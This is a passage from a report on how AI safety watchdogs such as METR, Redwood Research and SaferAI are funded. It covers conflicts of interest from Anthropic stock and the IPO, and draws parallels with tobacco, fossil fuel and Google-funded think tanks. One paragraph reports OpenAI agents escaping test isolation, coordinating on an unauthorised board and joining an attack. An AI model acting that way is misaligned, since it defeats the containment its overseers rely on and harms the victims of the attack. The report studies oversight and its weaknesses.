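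The effect is easiest to see in a private foundation, which must pay out 5% of its assets each year. Shares worth $500 million would add about $25 million to that annual requirement. If those shares rose to $7.7 billion, they would add $385 million. If the price then halved, the requirement would fall by more than $190 million.

Those two share values come from Kevin Bass, who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on X in September 2026 (kevinnbass, 2026). He wrote that Good Ventures Foundation's Anthropic stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that METR, which tests Anthropic's models, was "on Anthropic's payroll", and called for Congress to investigate.

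Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Good Ventures, have partly confirmed this through their spokesman, Mike Levine. He told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock. The article, excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, puts the stake's value in the billions of dollars. Levine would not name the nonprofit, so the couple have not confirmed that it is Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 predates the transfer, but its return for the year to June 2025 should list the shares if it received them.

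The growth Bass describes is plausible. His figures imply a rise of just over 15 times, and investors' valuation of Anthropic rose nearly 16 times, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in its last private funding round. If he used the price from that round, the same stake would have been worth about $11.7 billion on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic went public.

Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing personally when Anthropic's shares rise. Groups that the nonprofit might fund still have a conflict, and the transfer may even tie their prospects more closely to the share price, because the nonprofit has to use any gains for its charitable purposes, while a private owner could have spent them on houses or other companies.

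Neither Levine's statement nor Bass's post shows that the nonprofit has sold any shares to pay for grants. Anthropic was a private company until November, which made its shares harder to sell, so the couple's safety grants up to then probably came mostly from older wealth. The stake could still have made them more generous, since people who expect billions from one investment can afford to spend the rest of their money faster. Coefficient Giving's AI grants grew rapidly while Anthropic's value rose, but Coefficient Giving's staff also thought the work had become more urgent, which could explain the growth too.

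Moskovitz, a former non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, has publicly criticised the company. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Slowing down would probably reduce the value of the shares, so he evidently doesn't expect everyone he funds to protect that value. Still, criticising Anthropic is less risky for a billionaire than for a ten-person group that has to renew its grant.

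According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021 and is a board observer. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who stood to gain from a listing. Neither article gives the size of his stake or mentions a transfer like Moskovitz and Tuna's.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its stake later sold for $884 million, according to Fortune (2025). The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, so this early investment never became a large source of funding for safety groups.

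Personal ties add to the suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but objected that no mechanism ruled it out.

Funders of rights-focused groups have a smaller version of the same conflict. Even if the Ford Foundation's Anthropic shares were now worth 50 times the $5 million it paid, they would equal less than 2% of its endowment, so a fall in their value would barely affect what Ford can give.

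### The money still to come

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). In late October, OpenAI's listing was still a possibility (Kanchwala, *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*).

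Coefficient's Alexander Berger projected $40 billion a year in new giving, which he compared to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. That giving depends on both companies going public. Watchdogs may get only a small share, but even 1% would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny.

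| Source of money | Size | Rough value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares | $111 billion at the listing | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | $75 billion at the listing | Undecided in late October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion to $220 billion | The foundation |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake | Undisclosed | Billions of dollars | An unnamed nonprofit |

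The founders' figure is 80% of the value of their combined stock, which Varghese put at $139 billion in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* Anthropic's stock market filing describes their pledges as voluntary and revocable and doesn't specify the timing or recipients, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The founders may also give through donor-advised funds, which could keep their names out of a watchdog's records.

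Giving away their shares won't reduce the founders' control of the company. They jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. Their control isn't complete, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But a watchdog funded by these pledges would still be taking money from people who run the company it watches.

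The Public Benefit Fund is even closer to the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, so that it can give in different ways. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps including workers harmed by AI. The plan still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it on 18 October. Eight days later, the fund's recipients and governance were undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

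The board may also add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund's first 5% would be worth $50 billion. At $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth $105 billion. The fund would have more than doubled while the company grew by half, which would give any nonprofit that relied on the fund an unusually strong interest in Anthropic's success.

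Anthropic has promised that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The promise doesn't cover the company's other money, such as the $20 million it gave to Public First Action. It also may not stop the fund from paying a charity to test AI models or publish research on AI policy, since neither is normally considered lobbying.

Anthropic's employees are another source of money. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that a programme for early hires added three dollars for every dollar they donated, and that about half the staff take part in donation matching. Because these gifts come from many people with different interests, they will be harder to trace than the fund's, but a single angry donor is also less likely to be able to ruin a group.

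The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. Because the foundation controls OpenAI, its grants would give an evaluator a more direct conflict of interest than money from an early investor in Anthropic.

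### METR

Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll conflicts with METR's ban on money from AI companies and their employees. The ban covers staff donations that Anthropic matches and any gift Anthropic's founders make while they work there.

Bass argues more broadly that Anthropic's shares support the organisations that fund METR. The evidence that METR depends on those organisations is thin. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since deliberately found other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR's rules cover companies and their employees but not outside shareholders, so a foundation with most of its assets in Anthropic stock could still give to METR. Since METR doesn't publish how much each donor gives, outsiders can't work out how much of its budget depends on Anthropic's share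 price.

METR depends more clearly on access. It tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and no law requires either company to give it access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

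Anthropic likened the six to examiners who work inside a bank. Bank examiners answer to a regulator and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. The ban on vetoes protects a report once they have written it, but a company that disliked the first report might not offer the same terms again.

METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in was damaging to OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated during a security test, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is good evidence that METR will embarrass a company it relies on for access. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic's shares influence METR's work, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and someone trying to protect those shares would have had no reason to suppress the report.

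### Redwood Research

Redwood Research has a more acute version of the same problem. It helped OpenAI analyse the same attack, and its largest known backer is Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna. According to the Times, Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on and later fell out with its leaders. If this history influenced Redwood at all, it more likely made Redwood harsher towards OpenAI than more lenient.

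OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, perhaps because it trusted Redwood to be fair, or perhaps because few organisations do this kind of research. Redwood's part in the investigation therefore shows that its skills are valuable, but it is weak evidence of how Redwood would treat Anthropic after a similar incident.

Redwood's tax filings show how much a few grants matter to it. It reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and over two years its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million. The drop in revenue was probably less alarming than it looks, because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. Coefficient's $36 million grant in November 2025 equaled more than 12 years of spending at the 2024 rate.

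A grant that large can protect a group's independence for a while, because the group can offend its donor and still have money to operate. But Redwood may also use it to hire people and take on commitments that only another large grant could sustain. The pressure to avoid offending the donor would then return as the money ran low.

### SaferAI

SaferAI comes closest to a direct test, because it grades Anthropic alongside its competitors. It scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Its main funder, Tallinn, is an investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on its projects, including its rating method. SaferAI publishes that method, so readers can check its reasoning, but according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* it has no public conflict-of-interest policy.

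Anthropic has consistently come first in these ratings, although its score has fallen from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but those scores show only two. The newsletter also gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for AI safety in one place and as its total for all causes in another. Its account of SaferAI is best checked against the published ratings before anyone relies on it.

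If the scores are right, they are evidence against simple favoritism. A group that wanted to please an Anthropic investor would be unlikely to give the company 1.7 out of 5 and keep marking it down. But the ranking may matter more than the score. A business choosing between two AI suppliers may care only about which is safer, so ranking first could still help Anthropic sell its models, even with a low score.

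Anthropic may come first because it manages risk better than its rivals, or because the method rewards what Anthropic happens to do well. The presence of an Anthropic adviser makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. The downgrades alone don't show which explanation is right. If SaferAI tightened its standards and every company lost about half a point, it treated Anthropic the same as the others. If Anthropic's rivals lost a full point for similar conduct, SaferAI was lenient with Anthropic even though it lowered the company's score.

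### Whether Anthropic gets gentler treatment

People who worry about catastrophic risk do criticise Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, faults the company for barely mentioning extinction in its stock market filing and for "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and warns that its business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI. His article shows that such criticism is acceptable among people who care about AI safety. But because he writes as an individual commentator, it doesn't show whether an organisation that relies on funding from an Anthropic investor would publish the same criticism in a report.

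Harsh reports also don't show whether watchdogs avoided other studies. A group might grade Anthropic's safety policies severely yet never ask whether the company should stop training larger models. A convincing "yes" would threaten Anthropic's share price far more than a low grade. Moskovitz has called for companies to slow down, which makes him less likely to punish a grantee for asking that question, but a grantee may still not want to take the risk.

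The founder of Coordinal Research, a now-closed group that built tools for AI safety work, asked Coefficient for $1 million and was turned down. In a May 2026 postmortem quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he said the field had "effectively one big funder" and argued that it systematically produces too little of the work that would not happen otherwise. A rejected applicant has reason to blame the funder, and AI companies had also released features similar to his. Still, his account shows that projects can disappear before anyone sees the results, and that the questions that get studied can depend heavily on one funder's judgement. It doesn't suggest that Coefficient was protecting Anthropic.

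A fair test would compare how the same groups treat Anthropic and its rivals after similar conduct, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a company missing a safety commitment. Researchers could compare how quickly each group responded, how serious it judged the problem to be and what remedy it recommended. Counting critical reports would be misleading, because incidents can prompt reports. METR and Redwood, for example, examined OpenAI's agents after those agents carried out an attack.

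Blind grading would help test the ratings for bias. An editor could remove the names from the companies' safety policies and give them to assessors with no financial ties to any of the companies. Some assessors would recognise the writing, but if Anthropic's lead shrank sharply when its name was removed, readers would have good reason to doubt the original ranking.

The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants to evaluators could allow a stronger comparison. Suppose an evaluator funded by an Anthropic investor gives Anthropic 60 points out of 100 and OpenAI 50, while one funded by the OpenAI Foundation gives each company 55. That ten-point difference in Anthropic's lead could have many causes, including honest disagreement about method. If the same pattern appeared across a dozen pairs of evaluators that used the same criteria, and evaluators with neither kind of funding landed in between, the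 donors' shares would be a likely explanation. Researchers would still need ratings from before the grants to rule out the possibility that donors chose evaluators that already favored their companies.

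## What money did in the fights over tobacco and fossil fuels

People who distrust the funding of AI watchdogs often compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies. The tobacco industry is better documented because lawsuits forced its companies to release millions of pages of internal papers, some of which state what a company hoped to get for a gift. Research on fossil fuel money relies more on tax returns and published texts. These show which groups took money and what they wrote, but rarely what the donors wanted.

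### How tobacco companies chose research

In 1954, as studies began to link smoking with lung cancer, American tobacco companies set up a research-funding body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would pay independent scientists to find out whether the link was real. Internal papers later showed that they had created it for public relations, as Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*.

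A board of respected scientists reviewed many of the council's grants, but grants called special projects could bypass it. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions and also helped design studies and publicise the results. Special projects received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked company papers, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

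The lawyers used this research to suggest other causes of disease and to find friendly experts. As an example of the first, Abdalla and Abdalla cite work on whether keeping pet birds raised the risk of lung cancer. In a 1978 memo, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that special projects helped find scientists and doctors who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

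Most of the council's money went to work that had little to do with smoking's effects on health, and much of it was sound. In 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported. The council shifted the research agenda by choosing scientists whose questions were harmless to the companies, so a biologist who used this money to study the basic science of cancer didn't have to change any views.

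The same division is clearer in the grants of a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988. Over the next few years it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists, and 70% of those projects studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives, and almost two-thirds of those studied second-hand smoke. Six researchers funded by the center submitted statements to government hearings, and every statement supported the industry.

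In at least one case, the tobacco industry's involvement changed a result. A Japanese study published in 1981 had linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and the companies wanted evidence that its author had counted some smokers as non-smokers. They paid for a new study in Japan, which one of their law firms managed. An industry consultant published it in 1995 as sole author. One of the study's Japanese researchers, who hadn't known about the publication, still had the original data. He showed that the paper had left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

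Outsiders could have proved little of this before the mid-1990s. The companies had involved lawyers in research partly so that they could withhold scientific papers from courts as confidential legal material. Then whistleblowers leaked some of the papers. In 1998 the companies' settlement of a lawsuit by Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross released many more, and their separate agreement with 46 states added millions. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the second agreement also dissolved the council and the center, and a court ruling in 2006 barred the companies from re-creating them. Philip Morris had already started a similar programme in 2000. Three of the programme's six advisory board members had previous ties to the center.

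### Reviews of passive smoking

The best-known measurement of the link between tobacco money and scientific conclusions is Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero's *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Barnes and Bero examined 106 articles that summed up the research on second-hand smoke. Two trained assessors graded each article's quality without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero then checked which authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

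| Authors of the review | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Share concluding "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties (31 reviews) | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without such ties (75 reviews) | 10 | 65 | 13% |

They used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of an article is related to the odds of a given conclusion while holding the other features constant. The features were industry ties, quality, peer review, the disease under discussion and the year of publication. Only industry ties were related to the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two of the reviews with industry ties reached a conclusion unfavorable to the industry.

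Bero later described this as a difference of "about 90 times", but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 with industry ties and 10 to 65 without them, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment for other features. Reviews with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion (94% against 13%). This large gap also counts against the argument that readers should judge the work and ignore who paid for it, because an article's quality score did not predict which side it took.

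The study can't show whether money changed anyone's conclusion. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan to set up teams of scientists in several parts of the world "to keep the controversy alive". Companies with that aim would look first for scientists who already doubted the danger. That selection probably explains much of the gap, though the Japanese study shows that the industry was also willing to interfere with results.

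### Tobacco gifts to advocacy groups

Tobacco companies also gave money to groups outside research. More than 60 African American organisations took their money, including the NAACP, the National Urban League and the Congressional Black Caucus, according to UCSF's *Secret documents reveal tobacco industry influence on African American groups* (2002). Some of the ties went back to the 1950s, when these groups had few corporate supporters. The companies wanted to sell more cigarettes to Black customers and to gain allies against smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes.

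Taxes worried the tobacco companies most. Philip Morris staff estimated that price rises in 1982 and 1983 had led two million adults to quit and kept 600,000 teenagers from starting. The industry's main public argument was that cigarette taxes fall hardest on the poor, and a Black politician could make it more persuasively than a tobacco executive.

In 1981 the Congressional Black Caucus proposed a federal budget with a 10% rise in the tobacco tax. By 1984 it opposed any increase, for reasons that remain unclear. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, later arranged for about 20 Black newspapers to print articles against the tax by the caucus's chairman, Mervyn Dymally, who had received tobacco money. The institute took credit for persuading the caucus, but it had reason to exaggerate its success to the companies that funded it. Members of the caucus may also have opposed the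 tax sincerely, since it takes a larger share of income from poor smokers than from rich ones.

The companies' motives are easier to establish. In 1987, two members of the caucus asked Philip Morris to sponsor fashion shows at an annual event. The marketing department refused because it didn't want to reach that audience. A vice president for public affairs asked it to reconsider, pointing out that the company's Washington office needed the caucus's help on the tobacco tax, and Philip Morris paid. In 1991, Black state legislators in Michigan asked the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to support a hospital and youth groups in Detroit. According to a company memo, they pledged to support the industry in return.

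Groups that took the money did not all respond the same way. In January 1990 Reynolds planned to test a menthol cigarette called Uptown among Black smokers in Philadelphia. Local Black leaders organised against it, and the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, condemned it. Benjamin Hooks, who led the NAACP, asked Reynolds for a meeting but did not publicly oppose the cigarette, and he criticised its opponents for implying that Black people couldn't make their own choices. Reynolds cancelled the test within days. Hooks may have believed his argument, since he had made it in print the year before, but Reynolds had already listed him as someone to call on if Black communities protested.

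Some people inside the funded groups also dissented. In 1984 Mark Mitchell, an intern at the caucus's foundation, wrote to its director objecting to the free cigarettes at its events. The director forwarded the complaint to the Reynolds representative who supplied the cigarettes and asked for the industry's view. Three years later the caucus accepted sponsorship for its fashion shows but kept the name of a cigarette brand off the programme.

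Women's groups are a better test of bought silence, because lung cancer had overtaken breast cancer as the deadliest cancer among American women. Philip Morris sponsored women's organisations partly to keep tobacco off their agendas, and it had some success in winning them as allies. In August 1992 Alan Blum, an anti-smoking doctor, released some of the company's donation records. He told The Washington Post that they explained "the silence of so many otherwise reputable organizations" (*PM Donations Target Minority Groups*, 1992). Blum may well have been right, but women's groups also had abortion, pay and violence to deal with, and the records cover only what Philip Morris gave. To tell how much of the silence the company bought, we would need to compare these groups with similar ones that took no tobacco money.

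Gifts to hunger charities had a different purpose. A food bank has little reason to discuss cigarettes, so Philip Morris stood to gain from its good name, not its silence. An undated company document in Tobacco Tactics' *CSR Strategy* names hunger, the arts and higher education among the company's main areas of giving. A 1988 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Corporate philanthropy* lists "access to political decision makers" among the likely benefits of this kind of giving, and adds that it could help with legislators who were considering advertising bans or smoking restrictions. Malone and Tesler (2008), in *Corporate philanthropy, lobbying and public health policy*, found from about 800 company documents that Philip Morris gave to legislators' favourite causes and treated donations as part of its lobbying.

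The clearest attempt to shift an agenda comes from China. British American Tobacco supported the Beijing Liver Foundation, set up in 1997 by a charity that the company saw as an important opponent of smoking. According to a document quoted in *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy* (Fooks and Gilmore, 2013), the aim was to "divert the public attention from smoking and health issues to liver diseases". The plan depended on hepatitis being a serious problem in China, one on which the foundation's staff could do honest, useful work. The document shows what the company intended, but not that China's health ministry paid less attention to smoking as a result.

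Companies sometimes withdrew money, or threatened to. In 1994 the head of British American Tobacco's subsidiary in Bangladesh warned the tax authorities that a tobacco tax increase could leave the company with no cash for charitable donations. In Canada, Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting a law conference at the University of Toronto after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla describe the withdrawal as retribution. Punishing one recipient also warns the others, so a company may need to do it only once.

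### Money for groups that opposed climate action

The sociologist Robert Brulle made the first detailed map of who paid for opposition to climate policy in the United States. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), he used tax records from 2003 to 2010 to study 91 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. Their combined income was just over $900 million a year, of which Brulle could trace about $64 million to foundations, most of them conservative.

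The $900 million was these groups' entire income, and many of them also worked on taxes, schools or health care. Some news reports wrongly said that the groups were spending up to $1 billion a year fighting climate action. Some of the totals for AI safety funding also include money for other work.

Brulle also found that the money was becoming harder to trace. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil's foundation and from foundations linked to the Koch family, which owns a large oil and chemicals business, fell sharply late in the period. Over the same period, the share of foundation money coming from Donors Trust, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, grew from about 3% to almost a quarter. Brulle couldn't tell whether the same donors had moved their giving to Donors Trust. His evidence fits a selection effect, in which conservative foundations fund conservative institutions, but it doesn't show that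 a grant changed any group's position.

Justin Farrell, another sociologist, collected more than 40,000 texts that 164 such organisations had produced from 1993 to 2013 for *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016). He used a topic model, a program that sorts texts into themes by which words tend to appear together, and compared organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations with those that had not. The funded groups were more likely to produce texts that cast doubt on climate change. Their themes also changed differently over time, with more attention to claims that carbon dioxide is beneficial, for example.

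Farrell concluded that corporate money had influenced the content. That is possible, but the companies may have picked groups already moving in that direction. A grant from either donor could also mean that a group belonged to a network whose members shared arguments. *Hall of Mirrors*, the study of nonprofits' comments to regulators, partly addressed this problem by making comparisons over time.

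For *Favourability towards Natural Gas Relates to Funding Source of University Energy Centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score how positive the sentences were in about 1,700 reports from 26 university research centres. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres that relied less on the industry were more neutral about gas and more positive about solar and hydroelectric power.

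This is weaker evidence than the study of passive smoking, because it concerns the tone of reports rather than their findings. Researchers in those years could honestly favour gas, since burning it releases about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal, and the gas industry would naturally support centres that did. The industry's choice of centres could therefore explain the results at least as well as any influence its money had on them. Either way, a legislator who read only the funded centres' reports would have got a more favourable view of gas than one who read the others.

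### Money on the environmental side

AI watchdogs are more like environmental groups than like the think tanks Brulle studied, because their job is to scrutinise an industry. Environmental groups have taken industry money too. In 2012 *Time* magazine revealed that the Sierra Club, one of the largest, had secretly accepted more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010 from people connected with the gas industry. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, head of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy, and the money paid for the club's campaign to close coal plants.

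The club had opposed coal before the money came, so on coal McClendon was funding a position it already held. He had an obvious reason to help, since power companies that closed coal plants would buy more gas. It is harder to know what the club would have said about gas without the money. Its leader at the time, Carl Pope, described gas as a cleaner "bridge" to renewable energy, while fracking, the drilling method that Chesapeake used, alarmed some local chapters. Michael Brune, who replaced Pope in 2010, ended the arrangement and said he had turned down about $30 million more. The club later began a campaign against gas.

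That sequence suggests the money had made the club less critical of gas, but it isn't proof. The leadership had also changed, and evidence about leaks and water pollution from gas drilling was growing. The club also stopped depending on gas money for its coal campaign, because Michael Bloomberg pledged $50 million to the campaign in 2011. Members could not judge this for themselves until *Time* published the story.

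The NAACP's local chapters faced a similar conflict. In January 2020 *The New York Times* reported that chapters that had received money from electric utilities had sided with the utilities on new fossil fuel plants, energy efficiency and rooftop solar panels. A common argument was that homeowners with solar panels pay less towards the grid, which leaves poorer customers to pay more. As with cigarette taxes, the companies' argument about fairness was partly true, and a civil rights group could make it more credibly than they could.

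The NAACP's national office disagreed with these chapters. In 2019 it warned in *Fossil Fueled Foolery*, a guide to the industry's tactics, that companies used donations to win over community leaders. Influence is more plausible here than in most cases because the chapters' own national office had looked at the same questions and reached the opposite view. But no one has compared the chapters that took utility money with all those that didn't.

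Foundations can shape a movement even when they have no product to protect. In *Strategic Philanthropy in the Post-Cap-and-Trade Years* (2018), the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet analysed about $557 million in climate and energy grants from 19 large foundations between 2011 and 2015. Much of the money went to promoting renewable energy and efficiency, and to campaigns against fossil fuels. Very little went to nuclear power or to capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, although many energy researchers thought both would be needed.

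Nisbet's study is good evidence that funders can set an agenda by choosing which work to support, and it is the closest match for Coefficient Giving or Ford. The foundations didn't need to ask a group to drop nuclear power, because groups that wanted to work on it had to find money elsewhere. Nisbet favoured a wider mix of technologies, so his view of what was missing partly reflects his own priorities. He also couldn't tell how much the same groups would have worked on nuclear power with unrestricted money, since many environmentalists opposed it long before these grants.

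### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of what is known about the tobacco gifts depends on an archive of company documents, and no similar archive exists for AI companies. Without the tobacco archive, the fashion show would look like ordinary corporate charity and the Beijing Liver Foundation like a worthy cause. For AI companies, Abdalla and Abdalla can cite only scattered leaks, such as an instruction to Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. The lack of an archive isn't evidence of a secret plan, but it means the public record might look the same whether an AI company gives for any of the reasons tobacco companies had or for none of them.

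Two internal tobacco industry documents are relevant to suspicions about AI companies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes didn't work and promoted them to head off laws. Rodrigo Ochigame accused tech companies of using ethical principles in much the same way, but had no company document to prove it. In a 1996 memo quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *CSR*, a Philip Morris manager suggested that the industry could "exacerbate philosophical schisms" between campaigners against second-hand smoke and those who focused on young people. A company could exploit the split between safety-focused and rights-focused AI groups in the same way. Those groups divided without any company's help, though, and no public document shows a company trying to drive them further apart.

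Even the tobacco archive is one-sided, because it contains the donors' papers but few of the recipients'. It can show why Philip Morris paid for an event, but not necessarily why the caucus changed its mind about a tax. Historians of the Garland Fund have letters from both sides and still disagree about which side influenced the other.

The science on AI is also less settled. By the time Barnes and Bero did their study, the US Surgeon General had concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, so they could treat "not harmful" as the wrong answer. Nobody has established how large the risk of human extinction from AI is, or whether licensing would do more good than harm, so a watchdog's mild report might reflect its funders' influence or might be correct.

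Casper and colleagues present three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess who said each. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety. The quotations are strikingly similar, but a demand for more evidence is unreasonable only when there is already enough. In 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the 2024 letter was about catastrophes that had not happened.

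Tobacco companies always wanted people to worry less about their product, whereas many critics accuse AI safety donors of making people worry too much. The liver foundation is a closer parallel to the critics' case than the research on passive smoking, because it drew attention to one real danger to distract from another. Some critics on the left suspect that talk of extinction serves the same purpose. But the company wrote down its intention, whereas Dustin Moskovitz and other safety donors appear to believe in the danger they pay people to study.

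The tobacco companies also had a common interest, because they all sold cigarettes and faced the same lawsuits, and they shared a lobbying body and research councils. AI companies are more divided. Anthropic has funded one side of the fight over AI regulation, and OpenAI's president has funded the other. The energy industry is a closer comparison, because McClendon funded attacks on coal that were likely to help his own gas business. An AI company could likewise fund sincere criticism of practices that its rivals rely on more than it does. Readers wouldn't notice this if they checked only whether a watchdog was tough on the industry.

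Donors who hold shares in an AI company and pay for criticism of the industry have no good parallel in the tobacco fight, but they somewhat resemble the Rockefeller family, whose fortune came from Standard Oil. The Rockefeller Family Fund supported journalism about what ExxonMobil, a descendant of Standard Oil, had known about climate change. In 2016 the fund announced that it would sell its Exxon shares. This shows that donors can finance an attack on the source of their own wealth. But the Rockefellers had had more than a century to move their money elsewhere, and a fall in Exxon's share price would not have threatened most of their giving. A foundation with most of its assets in Anthropic would have much more to lose.

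AI companies have an advantage that tobacco companies lacked, because watchdogs that test unreleased AI models depend on the developers for access. Anyone could buy a packet of cigarettes and test the smoke, and researchers could study smokers without asking Philip Morris.

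## What money did in internet policy

Internet policy is the closest precedent for AI, because it involved many of the same companies and nonprofits. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were paying think tanks and digital rights groups before most AI watchdogs existed. No archive like the tobacco papers covers these payments, but a few disputes made private emails, sponsorship lists and court records public.

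### New America and Google

New America is a Washington think tank whose programmes raise their own grants. Eric Schmidt joined its board while running the software firm Novell and later became its chairman. By 2017 he was executive chairman of Google's parent company. He, his foundation and Google had by then given New America nearly $20 million, according to Washingtonian (2018). Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) puts the total at over $21 million, all from Google.

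Open Markets, a programme at New America, studied monopolies, and its director, Barry Lynn, criticised big tech companies. In 2016 he organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak against corporate concentration. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who ran New America, emailed him that the organisation was trying to expand its relationship with Google and that he was "imperiling funding for others". She asked for talking points to explain to Google why it had received so little notice. Lynn replied that New America had never made a practice of warning companies about events.

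New America had reasons to worry about money. Companies supplied 12% of its revenue in 2016, up from 5% two years earlier. It had no endowment, and its internal forecast for 2017 showed net assets falling by $11 million.

On 27 June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring one of its own services in search results. In New America's *Open Markets Applauds the European Commission's Finding Against Google* (2017), Lynn congratulated the regulators and urged American enforcers to separate ownership of networks from ownership of the products sold on them. New America posted the statement, took it down and then restored it. Schmidt complained, and within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave. She gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation. Lynn took the story to The New York Times, and New America fired him the day it appeared.

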